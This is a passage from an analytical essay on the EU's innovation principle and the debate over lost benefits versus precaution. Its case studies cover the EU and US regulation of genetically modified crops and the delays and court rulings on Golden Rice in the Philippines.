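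Renda and colleagues know that the Net-Zero Industry Act mentions the innovation principle, but they still describe the Commission's guidance on innovation as optional. They also think an older complaint, that the principle lacks a clear legal basis, remains largely valid. The Commission proposed the Act without a formal impact assessment, in which officials would normally have examined its effects on innovation.

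The Commission has also committed to a European Innovation Act. Its *Ensuring EU legislation supports innovation* describes the Act's purpose as setting a standard legal definition and basic principles for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. Such rules would give one innovation-friendly method a firmer legal basis, but they would not require officials to find out how much innovation a proposed law would prevent.

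### What officials are supposed to do

The guidance is now Tool #22, "Research and Innovation", in the Commission's Better Regulation Toolbox, a manual for officials who prepare and evaluate EU laws. A task force in the Commission's research department wrote the first version of the guidance in 2017. The tool covers a law from the first plans to the evaluation.

While officials are still deciding what to propose, they should ask whether the planned law could affect innovation. If so, they should plan to cover innovation in the public consultation and the impact assessment, in proportion to the likely effects. They should also look for future technologies that might make existing rules obsolete, and sketch several possible futures instead of assuming one. The research department is meant to help through an advisory service on how regulation and innovation interact.

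Under the guidance, officials should ask the public specific questions about innovation during the impact assessment and watch for bias in the answers, such as too few replies from new companies. Established firms have staff who answer consultations, while start-ups may not know about them and companies that do not exist yet cannot reply. This is the closest the guidance comes to addressing products that have not been invented yet.

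Officials then consider five features of the proposed law:

- whether it is flexible enough to accommodate technologies nobody foresees
- whether the cost of compliance would discourage innovators
- whether companies can tell what the law requires of them, and when it will come up for review
- whether the deadlines are realistic
- whether it would apply in the same way across the EU and fit with the rules for other sectors

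The guidance also suggests ways to draft the law. Officials can specify a result, such as a limit on a factory's emissions, and let companies choose the equipment. They can add a sunset clause, so that the law expires unless legislators renew it, or an experimentation clause, which permits trials under supervision. Under the "top-runner" approach, the required standard rises as better technology becomes available. This approach counts as innovation-friendly even though it can make the law stricter, because it rewards whoever improves the technology.

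When officials evaluate the law after it comes into force, they should check whether it has held back innovation. Between 2016 and 2020, companies could also propose an "innovation deal", in which they worked with the Commission and national authorities to find out whether an EU rule was blocking a new product and what to do about it. Participants completed only two, one on reusing and recycling electric-car batteries and one on treating wastewater.

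Renda and colleagues state that Tool #22 is not mandatory, and Reins and Ala-Lahti add that officials are not expected to use every tool in the toolbox every time. The Commission nevertheless says that the principle "requires" the consideration of innovation.

### What officials actually do

Andrea Renda and Felice Simonelli of the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, evaluated the innovation principle for the Commission in 2019. They saw potential in it but found that it had done very little to make EU law friendlier to innovation. Few officials knew about it, few had the skills to estimate effects on research, and those who applied it often did so as an afterthought. Its relation to the precautionary principle was also unclear.

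For the 2026 study, Renda and five co-authors used AI tools to search and score 219 impact assessments that the Commission completed between 2020 and 2025. They judged that 65–70 per cent of the proposals were moderately or highly relevant to innovation. Only 40 of the assessments, or 18 per cent, explicitly assessed effects on research and innovation. Even if all 40 concerned relevant proposals, officials assessed these effects for little more than a quarter of the relevant proposals, and they mostly described the effects without estimating their size.

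The search found only two assessments that mentioned the principle by name, one on technical criteria for climate-friendly investment and the other on a research partnership in metrology, the science of measurement. It found one reference to Tool #22, in the assessment for the AI Act, although the same study's chapter on the AI Act says there was no explicit reference.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal watchdog for impact assessments, had reported that 35 per cent of assessments in 2017–2018 covered research and innovation. That is about twice the later figure of 18 per cent, but the two figures come from different people, who may have counted differently. The counting method can change the result a lot, as a count by the European Parliament's research service, also cited by Renda and colleagues, shows. Of 143 assessments from 2019 to 2024, 24 covered effects on economic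 innovation and another 33 did so partially, so the share rises from 17 to 40 per cent if partial coverage counts. The real drop could therefore be smaller than the two figures suggest, and it is weak evidence that officials have lost interest.

Some of the work may also have moved to the competitiveness check, which the Commission introduced in 2023 and which includes questions about innovation. Officials carried it out in 29 of the 80 assessments that followed. But only 13 of the full set of 219 assessments included indicators of research or innovation in their analysis of competitiveness. A proposal's effect on European firms' costs or exports is different from its effect on products that do not exist yet, and easier to discuss.

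The reform of EU medicines law went better. Its declared aims included making Europe more attractive for pharmaceutical research, and officials compared how different periods of protection from competitors would affect the incentive to develop drugs. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected their first draft and asked for a stronger analysis of innovation, among other things. The officials revised it and defined indicators for measuring innovation later. The Board did not cite the innovation principle in its opinions on this or any other proposal in the sample, so it is hard to credit the principle with the improvement. Other possible explanations are that innovation was already a central aim of the reform and that the Board had the power to send drafts back.

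The opposite happened with the Commission's recent "omnibus" proposals, which amend several laws at once to simplify them. Renda and colleagues looked at two, on digital rules and on defence. The Commission produced no full impact assessment for either and expected innovation to follow from fewer and clearer rules. The researchers judged that the principle served there mainly "as a strategic narrative rather than an analytical tool". This should worry the principle's supporters as much as its critics, because assessments are meant to test whether a law's effect on innovation is real. Fewer rules do not always mean more innovation, since an unclear or missing rule can also deter investors.

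These findings carry some weight because neither Renda nor the department that published the study had much reason to be harsh. The department manages Tool #22, and Renda has long argued that the principle is useful. The study recommends a dedicated service to help officials measure effects on research, and an annual report on the results. As a more radical option, it suggests no longer applying the principle to each proposal and studying whole sectors instead, since a company may be able to cope with any one law but struggle with ten that overlap.

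### Useful, harmful or redundant?

Critics usually begin with the principle's origins. Corporate Europe Observatory calls it an industry invention and points out that the ERF's members included tobacco, oil and chemical companies, all with products that regulators want to restrict. The Greens trace the idea to the German chemical industry's association. Dirk Hudig, who chaired the ERF, replied that the tobacco companies had no part in launching or promoting the principle, though British American Tobacco is listed as a participant in at least one meeting about it with the research department in 2017. In a 2018 article, Reins, Kathleen Garnett and Geert van Calster had raised a similar suspicion, asking in the title whether the principle was "an industry trump".

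The history is a good reason to read the proposal carefully, but companies with a financial interest in weaker rules could still be right that officials overlook lost innovation. The more serious objection is that nobody has defined "innovation", so a company can say that almost any rule would harm it, and officials cannot easily check a claim about products that might have existed. If officials must respond to every such claim before they publish a proposal, companies gain a way to weaken it before the Parliament sees it. Documents that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained suggest that industry had trouble giving the Commission evidence that regulation was holding innovation back.

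Legal scholars at Leuven added in 2017 that the ERF's version covered "exclusively" jobs, growth and competitiveness, and so was out of balance with EU law's other aims. This criticism of the ERF's text was fair, but it applies much less to the Commission's definition, which includes environmental and social goals.

The broader definition draws the opposite complaint from Reins and Ala-Lahti, who conclude that the principle is superfluous because the EU's existing principles already cover everything in it. The treaty article on sustainable development also commits the EU to a competitive economy and to promoting scientific and technological advance. The precautionary principle, as EU law applies it, already requires officials to weigh the costs and benefits of a measure. Because the innovation principle only repeats these duties, calling it a principle gives it unwarranted status.

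Renda and Simonelli defended the innovation principle in 2019 as a complement to precaution that would make innovation more prominent at every stage of policymaking. They argued that the Commission had developed the idea carefully after taking it over from industry, and that the established companies behind it had not asked anyone to sacrifice precaution.

Reins and Ala-Lahti have the stronger legal argument. But the 2026 figures suggest that officials neglect effects on innovation despite their duty to consider them. A checklist could help with that even if it added nothing to their legal duties. Tool #22 has not helped much so far, because officials can skip it and usually do. The best argument for the tool therefore supports enforcing it, perhaps by having the Regulatory Scrutiny Board reject assessments that ignore it, as the Board already rejects weak assessments on other grounds.

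Enforcing the principle would not necessarily favour industry. Renda and colleagues draw on research which finds that strict rules can promote innovation if legislators time and design them well, so an honest assessment might support a tougher law. Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex argues in Corporate Europe Observatory's history that innovation can take many directions, and that restricting one product can move money and talent to another. An official who counts only the banned product will therefore overstate the loss.

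### Permissionless innovation

American advocates of innovation usually want something stronger than an assessment. In July 1997 the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, its policy for the young commercial internet. The administration wanted the private sector to lead and governments to avoid undue restrictions on online trade. Where law was necessary, it should be "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple". The administration preferred industry codes of conduct to new regulation, including on privacy. The framework was a policy statement and bound nobody, but through it the administration told companies that they could launch an online service without waiting for approval.

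Adam Thierer, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, turned this attitude into a general doctrine in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that governments should allow experiments with new technologies and business models by default, unless opponents make a compelling case that an experiment will seriously harm society. The law can deal with lesser problems as they appear. His main reason is that a society that bases policy on worst-case scenarios will miss many of the best ones. He also argued that people learn by trial and error, so rules that prevent errors also prevent people from learning from them.

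The European principle leaves open who bears the burden of proof, while permissionless innovation places it on whoever wants to restrict a new product. They must make a compelling case that the product would cause serious harm, so it stays on the market if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Frank Howard took much the same position in 1925 when he said that only proof could justify stopping leaded petrol. An EU official could follow every line of Tool #22 and still require a company to prove its product safe before selling it. Under permissionless innovation, the official would need a compelling justification for that requirement.

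Thierer accepts stricter rules for some dangers, especially where the harm is highly probable, immediate, and catastrophic or irreversible. Supporters of precaution would agree. The two sides disagree about grave harms whose probability nobody knows, because neither regulators nor companies can show whether such a harm is highly probable.

The two ideas are easy to confuse, partly because some Americans use the European name for the American doctrine. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wants an innovation principle to guide the law on digital technology. In a 2019 report on artificial intelligence, its analysts Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin described the principle as the view that most new technologies are beneficial and pose little risk, so governments should encourage them. This is a presumption in favour of the product, whereas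 the chief executives who wrote to Brussels in 2013 had asked only that officials consider the effect on innovation.

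## Do lost benefits defeat the case for precaution?

Supporters of the innovation principle and of permissionless innovation argue that caution can also harm people. If a rule keeps a useful product off the market, the people it would have helped are worse off, and a regulator who counts only the product's dangers will miss that harm. This is correct and can be a good reason to reject a particular rule. But the argument doesn't defeat the case for precaution in general, and it often relies on forecasts from people who stand to profit from the product.

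### The argument from promised benefits

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The technology will bring a benefit.
2. The proposed rule will prevent or delay that benefit.
3. Losing the benefit is itself a harm.
4. So anyone who wants to guard against harm must count the lost benefit against the rule.

Hewson (2021) wrote *A British Innovation Principle* for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. Hewson argues that if officials apply precaution "only slightly too vigorously", the lost progress may outweigh the avoided dangers. In Hewson's view, the early Covid vaccine programmes showed that doing nothing is also risky.

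The first premise needs evidence that the product works in ordinary use and does more good than the best alternative, as well as an estimate of how many people would use it and how soon. Trials and sales in another country can supply some of this. But before a launch, often only the maker has studied the product closely, so the maker's forecast takes the place of evidence.

The probability of a benefit matters as much as its size. The ECNH defines an opportunity as the product of the two, by analogy with risk. A company that announces only that its drug might save 10,000 people leaves out the probability. The expected number of lives saved is 5,000 if the drug has an even chance of working, and 100 if the chance is one in a hundred.

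Assessing the second premise requires working out what would have happened without the rule. The product might have failed anyway for lack of buyers, or a rival might have supplied the same benefit more safely. The rule might have delayed the product by only a few months. At a hearing in the German parliament in 2017, Markus Steilemann of the chemical industry's association described a trend in which people conceive innovative ideas in Europe and turn them into products elsewhere. The ECNH asked what evidence there was for this trend and whether precaution had really harmed innovation. Even if the trend exists, differences in investment or market size might explain it. Comparing countries with different safety rules would help only if the countries were otherwise similar.

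The third premise is a moral claim, and ethical theories disagree about it. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, treat a death from a missing medicine the same as a death from a dangerous one. Deontologists, who believe that some duties hold whatever the results, mostly put the duty not to harm people ahead of the duty to help them. The ECNH explains that, on the deontological view, providing new food or medicine may fall under a duty to help, but nobody has a duty to build a faster mobile network, though companies may build one if its risks are acceptable.

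Some defenders of precaution use this distinction to give lost benefits less weight. Steel objects in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that a government acts when it imposes a rule, so if the rule hurts people, the government has harmed them and not merely failed to help. His objection is convincing where a rule causes deaths, but the precautionary principle was never meant to prevent a company's lost profit or a customer's lost convenience.

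If all three premises hold, officials must count the lost benefit, as EU law already requires. To show that the rule is a mistake, its opponents must also show that the loss is larger than the harm the rule would prevent. That means estimating the size and probability of both, which people who make the argument often fail to do.

### Risks on every side

Sunstein uses lost benefits to argue more broadly that the precautionary principle leads "in no direction at all". The version he attacks calls for regulation whenever there is a plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation can create such risks too. Long testing of new medicines, for example, protects patients from bad drugs but also delays their access to good ones, a problem known as drug lag. A principle that forbids every risky step would therefore forbid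 both strict and lax testing.

His arsenic example shows how complicated the accounting can become. The Clinton administration wanted to lower the arsenic limit for American drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. The new limit would cost more than $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would force some water companies to close, and that their customers would dig wells whose water contained even more arsenic.

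Spending money on safety may also cause deaths by making people poorer. One disputed estimate is one death for every $7.25 million spent, which would mean about 28 deaths a year from the arsenic rule. The rule's net effect might then be 84 lives saved a year or 23 lost, depending on which end of the range is right. Sunstein does not endorse the estimate, but his argument requires only that the effect be possible, because a principle that applies to every plausible danger also applies to this one.

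Sachs answers that such a side effect is easy to name but very hard to measure. He doubts that regulators could find out how many households would switch to wells, or how dirty those wells would be. He also warns that opponents can use unmeasured side effects to scare legislators away from a rule that people need.

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener gave the best-known account of these side effects in their 1995 book *Risk versus Risk*. They distinguish the target risk, which a rule is meant to reduce, from countervailing risks, which the rule creates. Countervailing risks reduce the good that the rule does and sometimes outweigh it. Sunstein gives the example of a ban on nuclear power, which could lead a country to burn more coal.

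A countervailing risk differs from a lost benefit. The ban on nuclear power would give up some electricity, which is a lost benefit. If coal plants replaced that electricity, they would add air pollution, which is a new hazard. The hazard is often easier to prove because people have lived with it for a long time, and the effects of coal smoke on the lungs are already known. The benefits of an untried technology are much less certain, so evidence for countervailing risks shouldn't lend credibility to every claim about lost innovation.

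Rules can also have good side effects. A law that cuts carbon dioxide, for instance, may also cut sulphur dioxide. The legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz, whom Sachs cites, call these ancillary benefits and see no reason to count them less than countervailing risks. Read and O'Riordan, in *The precautionary principle under fire*, mention some evidence that crime fell because countries took lead out of petrol. If that is right, even the supporters of unleaded petrol underestimated its benefits.

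Steel accuses people who study risk trade-offs of looking only for bad side effects. In his review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Neil Manson replies that this is a complaint about how people have used the method, and that the method also allows them to count good side effects.

Sunstein's objection is also of limited use to advocates of innovation. If restricting a product and permitting it are both risky, permitting it by default is not safe either. Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle and wants regulators to consider all the risks of a decision, including those of leaving a product unregulated.

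### Can precaution avoid paralysis?

Some philosophers would apply the precautionary principle only to plausible dangers. As Hopster puts it, nobody should have to take precautions against every catastrophe that someone can dream up. This restriction rules out fanciful fears, but Steel points out that it doesn't remove the contradiction. The harm from a precaution can be as plausible as the harm it is meant to prevent, in which case the principle still supports both taking the precaution and forgoing it.

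Gardiner, Steel and Sachs each offer a more substantial reply. DDT is a good test of all three replies because critics of precaution often cite it. This insecticide harms the environment and may harm human health, but it also kills the mosquitoes that spread malaria. A worldwide ban could increase malaria deaths in poor countries.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would limit the principle to possible catastrophes. His version uses a decision rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Steel lists four conditions that have to hold before Gardiner's version applies:

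- Nobody knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes.
- The precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe.
- The precaution costs very little.
- Every alternative might end in catastrophe.

A total ban on DDT fails the third condition wherever malaria is common, because the losses include people's lives. Gardiner's principle therefore avoids the contradiction by not recommending the ban, but it doesn't determine what to do instead. Steel objects that when all four conditions hold, the decision is so easy that many other rules would lead to the same choice. Many philosophers seem willing to accept a narrow principle. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, report growing support for principles that cover only catastrophes.

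The third condition causes a particular difficulty in disputes over innovation. If a lost benefit counts as a cost, Gardiner's principle no longer applies to a technology whose promised benefit is large enough. A company could therefore escape the principle just by promising large benefits, unless someone checks the promise.

Steel's solution is to require proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency means that a precautionary rule must not recommend against the same measure it calls for. Efficiency means that officials should choose the cheapest measure that meets the consistency requirement.

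Suppose a rule forbids anything that credible evidence links to serious harm to human health. If the evidence against DDT meets that standard, the rule forbids DDT. It also forbids a total ban on DDT, because credible evidence links the loss of DDT to malaria. The rule could still allow a ban on spraying crops that permitted mosquito control, and officials would then look for the cheapest version that worked.

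Steel applies the same test to climate change, which could severely harm many millions of people. He cites an estimate that an effective carbon tax would reduce world output by 1 to 3.5 per cent by 2050. He does not consider that a catastrophe, so a rule against catastrophes recommends the tax without also recommending against it. Manson objects that Steel never defines a catastrophe clearly or explains how to compare an economic one with a medical one. This weakness matters when the promised benefits are very large, because their supporters may describe losing them as a catastrophe too.

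Sachs replies that the strong principle only sets a default. The proponent can overcome it, and legislators can write exceptions for trade-offs they already know about, as governments did with DDT. The 2001 Stockholm Convention banned the production and use of DDT but let countries keep using it against mosquitoes if they registered that intention. Those countries had to draw up a plan that included a search for alternatives.

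Sachs finds the same approach in more ordinary laws. Every American state requires doctors to have a licence, even though this reduces the number of doctors in places that are short of them. The US Food and Drug Administration has three programmes that bring important drugs to market faster, but manufacturers must still win approval. Legislators evidently chose a default in these cases without being paralysed.

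The DDT exception, however, was fairly easy to write because DDT was already known to kill the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Legislators cannot write an exception for a benefit that nobody has thought of yet, so they can only give the inventor a way to apply for one.

Sunstein anticipated replies like these, arguing that once people amend the principle to avoid paralysis, it starts to look like an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Sachs can accept much of this, since his version allows such a comparison as long as the applicant bears the burden of proof. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* classes Steel's version, along with Gardiner's, among those that can recommend caution where standard cost-benefit analysis would not.

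The paralysis objection therefore works against a principle that forbids every possible risk, but not against the versions Steel and Sachs defend, because those take the downsides of precaution into account.

### Is a lost benefit as bad as a harm?

Even people who count lost benefits may give them less weight than harms, because a delayed benefit can still arrive later, while some harms are permanent. Read and O'Riordan argue that irreversible harms matter far more than ordinary gains and losses, and that even an unlikely outcome outweighs any benefit if it is bad enough. Waiting also has value if better evidence is on the way.

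But delay can do permanent harm to the people who are waiting. If a drug would save 1,000 people a year, an unnecessary two-year review leads to 2,000 deaths that later approval can't undo. Read and O'Riordan's argument also counts against refusing a new technology that might prevent a catastrophe, because refusal is then the choice with the terrible worst case. The difference between delay and permanent harm is therefore a good reason for caution about products that offer convenience or modest savings, but a much weaker one for caution about medicines.

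The people who gain from a product also often aren't the ones who bear its risks. A patient who takes a new drug may get both the cure and the side effects, but with leaded petrol, pedestrians breathed the exhaust from cars that gave their drivers more miles to the gallon. Many deontologists hold that nobody may impose an unacceptably high risk on others, however much someone else would gain.

Defenders of innovation can reply that the people harmed by delay are unseen and do not lobby. A patient who dies because a drug was not approved may never have heard of it, so the family has no reason to complain. Regulators are more likely to hear from the victims of a drug they approved. Sunstein adds that people who might benefit from genetically modified food could be as politically disadvantaged as the environment that precaution is supposed to protect.

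This is a serious objection, but companies do lobby for some of these people, as the twelve chief executives did in 2013. Read and O'Riordan think that well-financed industries are already too successful at making regulators doubt evidence of harm. A company's interests match those of its future customers only when the customers can pay, so poor people and people with rare diseases may have nobody to represent them. The victims of slow, widespread pollution are also hard to see. Officials should look for both groups, and they have no general reason to assume that the unseen beneficiaries outnumber the unseen victims.

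A company can also forecast great benefits before approval and lose little if they never arrive, because by then the product is on sale. But evidence of harm can take decades to appear, and chronic disease may show up only after millions of people have used the product.

Campaigners who wrongly predict a disaster rarely suffer for it either, and competitors may profit from the alarm. Sunstein suspects European farmers of invoking precaution to keep out American rivals who grow genetically modified crops. A company may have spent large sums developing a product before it promises anything, but the spending shows confidence in sales more than in the benefit to society, because a product can make money while doing its users little good. Unlike campaigners, scientists can damage their reputations by raising a false alarm, and Read and O'Riordan think this makes them too slow to give warnings.

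People can easily promise benefits or warn of harms without evidence. That is a reason to examine the evidence for each claim and what the person making it stands to gain or lose, rather than to dismiss benefits and believe warnings.

### Should benefits and harms meet the same standard of proof?

In 1925 Frank Howard wanted proof of harm before anyone stopped the sale of leaded petrol, but he offered only an estimate of its benefits. Regulators can make the opposite mistake by restricting a product on suspicion and then demanding certainty about its benefits. Claimed benefits and claimed harms should start with the same standard of proof. Steel's consistency requirement supports this, because it applies the same rule and the same threshold of evidence to the product and to the precaution.

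In the *Pfizer* case, the judges refused to let EU institutions act on conjecture about harm. A company that welcomes that protection cannot reasonably ask officials to accept conjecture about benefits. If no trial or track record supports a company's forecast of benefits, officials should give it no more weight than a fear of harm that no study supports.

If a few credible studies of harm are enough to restrict a product, supporters of precaution should also count its benefits when a few credible studies support them. The ECNH disagrees. It holds that when serious harm is possible and the probabilities are unknown, a mere promise of benefit is irrelevant to whether a product should be authorised, although officials should collect data on it. Yet by its own account, the probability of harm is just as unknown. The committee can justify this difference in treatment to deontologists, who put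 the duty not to harm first, but someone who rejects that ranking has no obvious reason to ignore the benefit completely.

Equal standards are only a starting point, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Read and O'Riordan note that nobody would board a plane if experts were only 99 per cent sure it was safe, yet a much weaker consensus about a danger can be enough to worry us. Philosophers of science call this the argument from inductive risk. How much evidence we should require before accepting a claim depends partly on what happens if we are wrong. This could justify a higher standard for a claim of safety than for a warning, but it could also justify acting on early evidence that a drug works if the patients would otherwise die.

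Manson warns against making this adjustment more than once. If scientists lower their standard for finding a harm, and regulators then apply a precautionary rule to the scientists' report, the same concern counts twice. It is safer for scientists to report how strong the evidence is on each side, and for decision-makers to explain any departure from equal standards.

Companies can meet a demanding standard of evidence for benefits, as they do with new medicines. Benefits are also often easier to test than harms. A few hours in a laboratory can show that an additive stops an engine from knocking, but not whether the engine's exhaust will poison people over twenty years. Companies that promise early benefits should therefore find it easier to produce evidence than people who warn of slow harms.

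Sometimes neither side can meet the standard. The outcome then depends on the default, and holding both sides to the same standard does not settle which default a legislature should choose. The ECNH recommends collecting data on benefits and harms together, within limits that keep serious harm very unlikely. It also concedes that an innovation principle would have some justification if regulators tended to stay cautious after learning that the risks were acceptable. Before a new product is on sale, officials can also use evidence of how well similar promises have turned out.

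## What became of the promises made for genetically modified crops?

Farmers have grown genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale since 1996, long enough to check the promises and warnings about them against results. Most of these crops carry a gene that scientists took from another species. Supporters promised higher yields, less pesticide and more nutritious food. Insect-resistant crops have delivered much of the first two. Golden Rice, the most famous promise of better nutrition, has barely reached farmers, partly because of regulators and courts and partly because an early version grew badly. The illnesses that opponents feared have not appeared, but weeds that survive herbicide have become a serious problem.

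### Two defaults

Nobody may plant or sell a GM crop in the EU without authorisation. Directive 2001/18, which replaced a 1990 law, requires the developer to assess the risks to health and the environment, including delayed and indirect effects such as the spread of the new gene to wild plants. A 2003 regulation covers GM food and animal feed. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews the developer's evidence, and national governments then vote. If they cannot agree, the European Commission decides.

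The United States has no statute specifically for GM crops. In the *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), the Reagan administration concluded that existing laws were enough and divided oversight among three agencies. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would judge food from a new plant variety by what the food contained, regardless of how the plant was bred. It presumed that most added genes, and the substances they produce, were as safe as what people already ate.

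| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| To plant the crop | The developer must show that it is safe for health and the environment, and must monitor it after release | The developer must usually show the Department of Agriculture that it is unlikely to be a worse plant pest than the ordinary crop |
| To sell it as food | The developer must show that it has no adverse effects on health | The developer is responsible for safety but needs approval only if the food contains an unusual added substance |
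| If the plant makes its own insecticide | The same authorisation covers this | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must approve the insecticide, weighing risks against benefits |

The American rules are stricter than permissionless innovation, since a maize plant that makes its own insecticide needs approval before sale. Developers nearly always consult the FDA about food, though they do not have to. But if the FDA came to doubt an ordinary GM food already on sale, the agency would have to make the case for removing it. In the EU the developer has the burden of proof from the start, and a crop's usefulness does not count in its favour in the safety assessment.

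### The moratorium and the WTO

From October 1998 the EU approved no new GM crops for more than five years, although no law required this moratorium. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products, and together they had enough votes to do it. Several governments also banned crops that the EU had already approved. The moratorium ended in May 2004, a month after the new labelling rules took effect, when the Commission allowed imports of an insect-resistant sweetcorn.

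The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. WTO rules on food safety and plant health require governments to base their measures on a risk assessment and to complete approval procedures without undue delay. In *European Communities – Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006), usually called *EC-Biotech*, a WTO panel found that the moratorium had caused undue delay, and it also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined.

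The panel ruled against the national bans for a different reason. Under WTO rules, a government may provisionally restrict a product if there is too little scientific evidence for a risk assessment. But the EU's scientific committees had already assessed these crops and found no grounds for a ban. The panel held that there was enough evidence for a risk assessment, and that the governments had not based their bans on one of their own.

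The panel's decision in *EC-Biotech* was much narrower than the defeat for precaution that many people remember. The panel did not rule on whether GM crops are safe or whether the EU may require approval before sale. It also declined to settle the EU's argument that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, noting that lawyers still disagreed about this. It accepted that a cautious regulator may need time, within reasonable limits. The EU could therefore keep its default and its burden of proof, but it had to reach decisions.

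The EU resumed approvals of GM crops, mostly for imported food and feed. In 2015, however, it let national governments ban the cultivation of authorised crops for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. At the time, European farmers were growing only one GM crop, a maize that the EU had approved in 1998.

### Golden Rice

Vitamin A deficiency weakens children's resistance to infection and can blind them. For years the World Health Organization estimated that 250,000 to 500,000 children went blind from it annually, and that half of them died within a year of losing their sight. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and their colleagues announced a rice that makes beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. *Time* magazine put Potrykus on its cover that July, with the claim that the rice could save a million children a year.

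The first version of Golden Rice contained little beta-carotene. In 2005 researchers at the seed company Syngenta replaced one of its genes with a gene from maize, which increased the amount up to 23-fold. In a 2009 experiment, five healthy American adults ate the rice and their bodies converted the beta-carotene efficiently. This was good evidence that the idea could work, but not that the rice would prevent blindness among malnourished children. A study of Chinese children also found efficient conversion, but the journal retracted it in 2015 because of failures in ethical review and consent.

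The developers claimed less than the magazine did. According to the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024), they said the rice should complement existing programmes by supplying part of the average person's vitamin A requirement.

Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman produced the best-known estimate of the losses from delay in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014). They calculated that the Indian government must have perceived costs of at least $199 million a year from Golden Rice to justify not approving it, even after allowing for the value of waiting when a release might be irreversible and better information might arrive. They also calculated that the delay had lost India about 1.4 million life-years over the decade.

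That number depends on whether farmers would have planted the rice, and whether poor families would have bought it and eaten enough of it. It also depends on what other programmes would have achieved in the meantime. In the Philippines, for example, national surveys found that vitamin A deficiency among young children fell from about 40 per cent in 2003 to about 15 per cent in 2008, while the government was handing out vitamin capsules. By 2013 it had risen to about 20 per cent, so the capsules had not solved the problem.

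For most of the decade that Wesseler and Zilberman counted, nobody had a Golden Rice variety that farmers would have wanted, so their weakest assumption is that it was ready from the early 2000s and only needed approval. The International Rice Research Institute reported in 2014 that the version developers first chose for the Philippines yielded less than local varieties in field trials. Indian scientists who bred the same version into a popular local rice found stunted, pale plants, and in 2017 they traced the problem to the inserted DNA, which had interrupted a gene the plant needs for growth. The developers switched to another version and applied in February 2017 for permission to run field trials and use it as food in the Philippines.

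Opponents of GM crops cannot attribute the whole delay to problems with the plant, though. Potrykus has long argued that safety rules delayed the first outdoor trials and forced the developers to commit early to a single version. Activists also destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013. With easier access to fields, breeders might have discovered the yield problem years sooner. Nobody has convincingly separated the delay caused by regulation from the delay caused by ordinary breeding difficulties, so the figure of 1.4 million is best read as an estimate of what India might have gained from a finished product.

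### Approved, then stopped

The Philippines approved field trials of Golden Rice in May 2019 and in July 2021 became the first country to approve commercial planting. Regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already cleared the rice as food, according to *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice*, published by ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology. But the FDA said in 2018 that the rice contained too little beta-carotene to be labelled as a source of vitamin A in the United States.

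In October 2022, MASIPAG, a Philippine network of farmers and scientists, joined Greenpeace and others in asking the Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. Civil society groups had complained since 2017 that there were no independent risk assessments and no real public consultation. The Supreme Court referred the case to the Court of Appeals, which revoked the planting permit on 17 April 2024. The appeals court also stopped work on Bt eggplant, which makes an insecticidal protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). According to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), the court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' environmental effects.

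The Rio Declaration uses almost the same phrase, but only to stop governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for delay. It does not make uncertainty a sufficient reason to stop a product. As the EU judges recognised in *Pfizer*, no developer could ever establish full certainty. Philippine court rules go further than Rio by requiring judges to give the right to a healthy environment the benefit of the doubt.

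In December 2015 the Philippine Supreme Court permanently banned field trials of Bt eggplant as a precaution, fearing irreversible contamination. It set that decision aside seven months later because the trials were already over. The judges added that a ruling on the merits could hold back research, and that the trial data might help scientists assess the crop. A ban on trials prevents people from learning whether the ban is necessary, much as Francis Patterson warned about leaded petrol in 1925.

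In August 2024 the Court of Appeals dropped one item of its order but kept the ban on planting. The developer, the Philippine Rice Research Institute, asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ban. Manila Bulletin, citing the US Department of Agriculture, reported in December 2025 that the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and that government projects to support the rice had stopped.

Other GM crops have done better in the Philippines. Farmers were growing GM maize on 741,000 hectares by February 2025. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that regulators approved a GM rice with extra iron and zinc for commercial planting in April 2026. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that MASIPAG has objected to that rice too, citing weak safeguards and risks to crop diversity and farmers' livelihoods.

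Industry has meanwhile tried to change how Philippine judges view the precautionary principle. ISAAA ran a workshop with the seed and pesticide company Bayer in 2025, where participants called for a "calibrated, risk-based application" of the principle. A second event in autumn 2026, with the trade group CropLife, included representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals. Judges may well benefit from learning the science, but not when the people teaching them have a financial interest in the outcome.

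### What farmers gained

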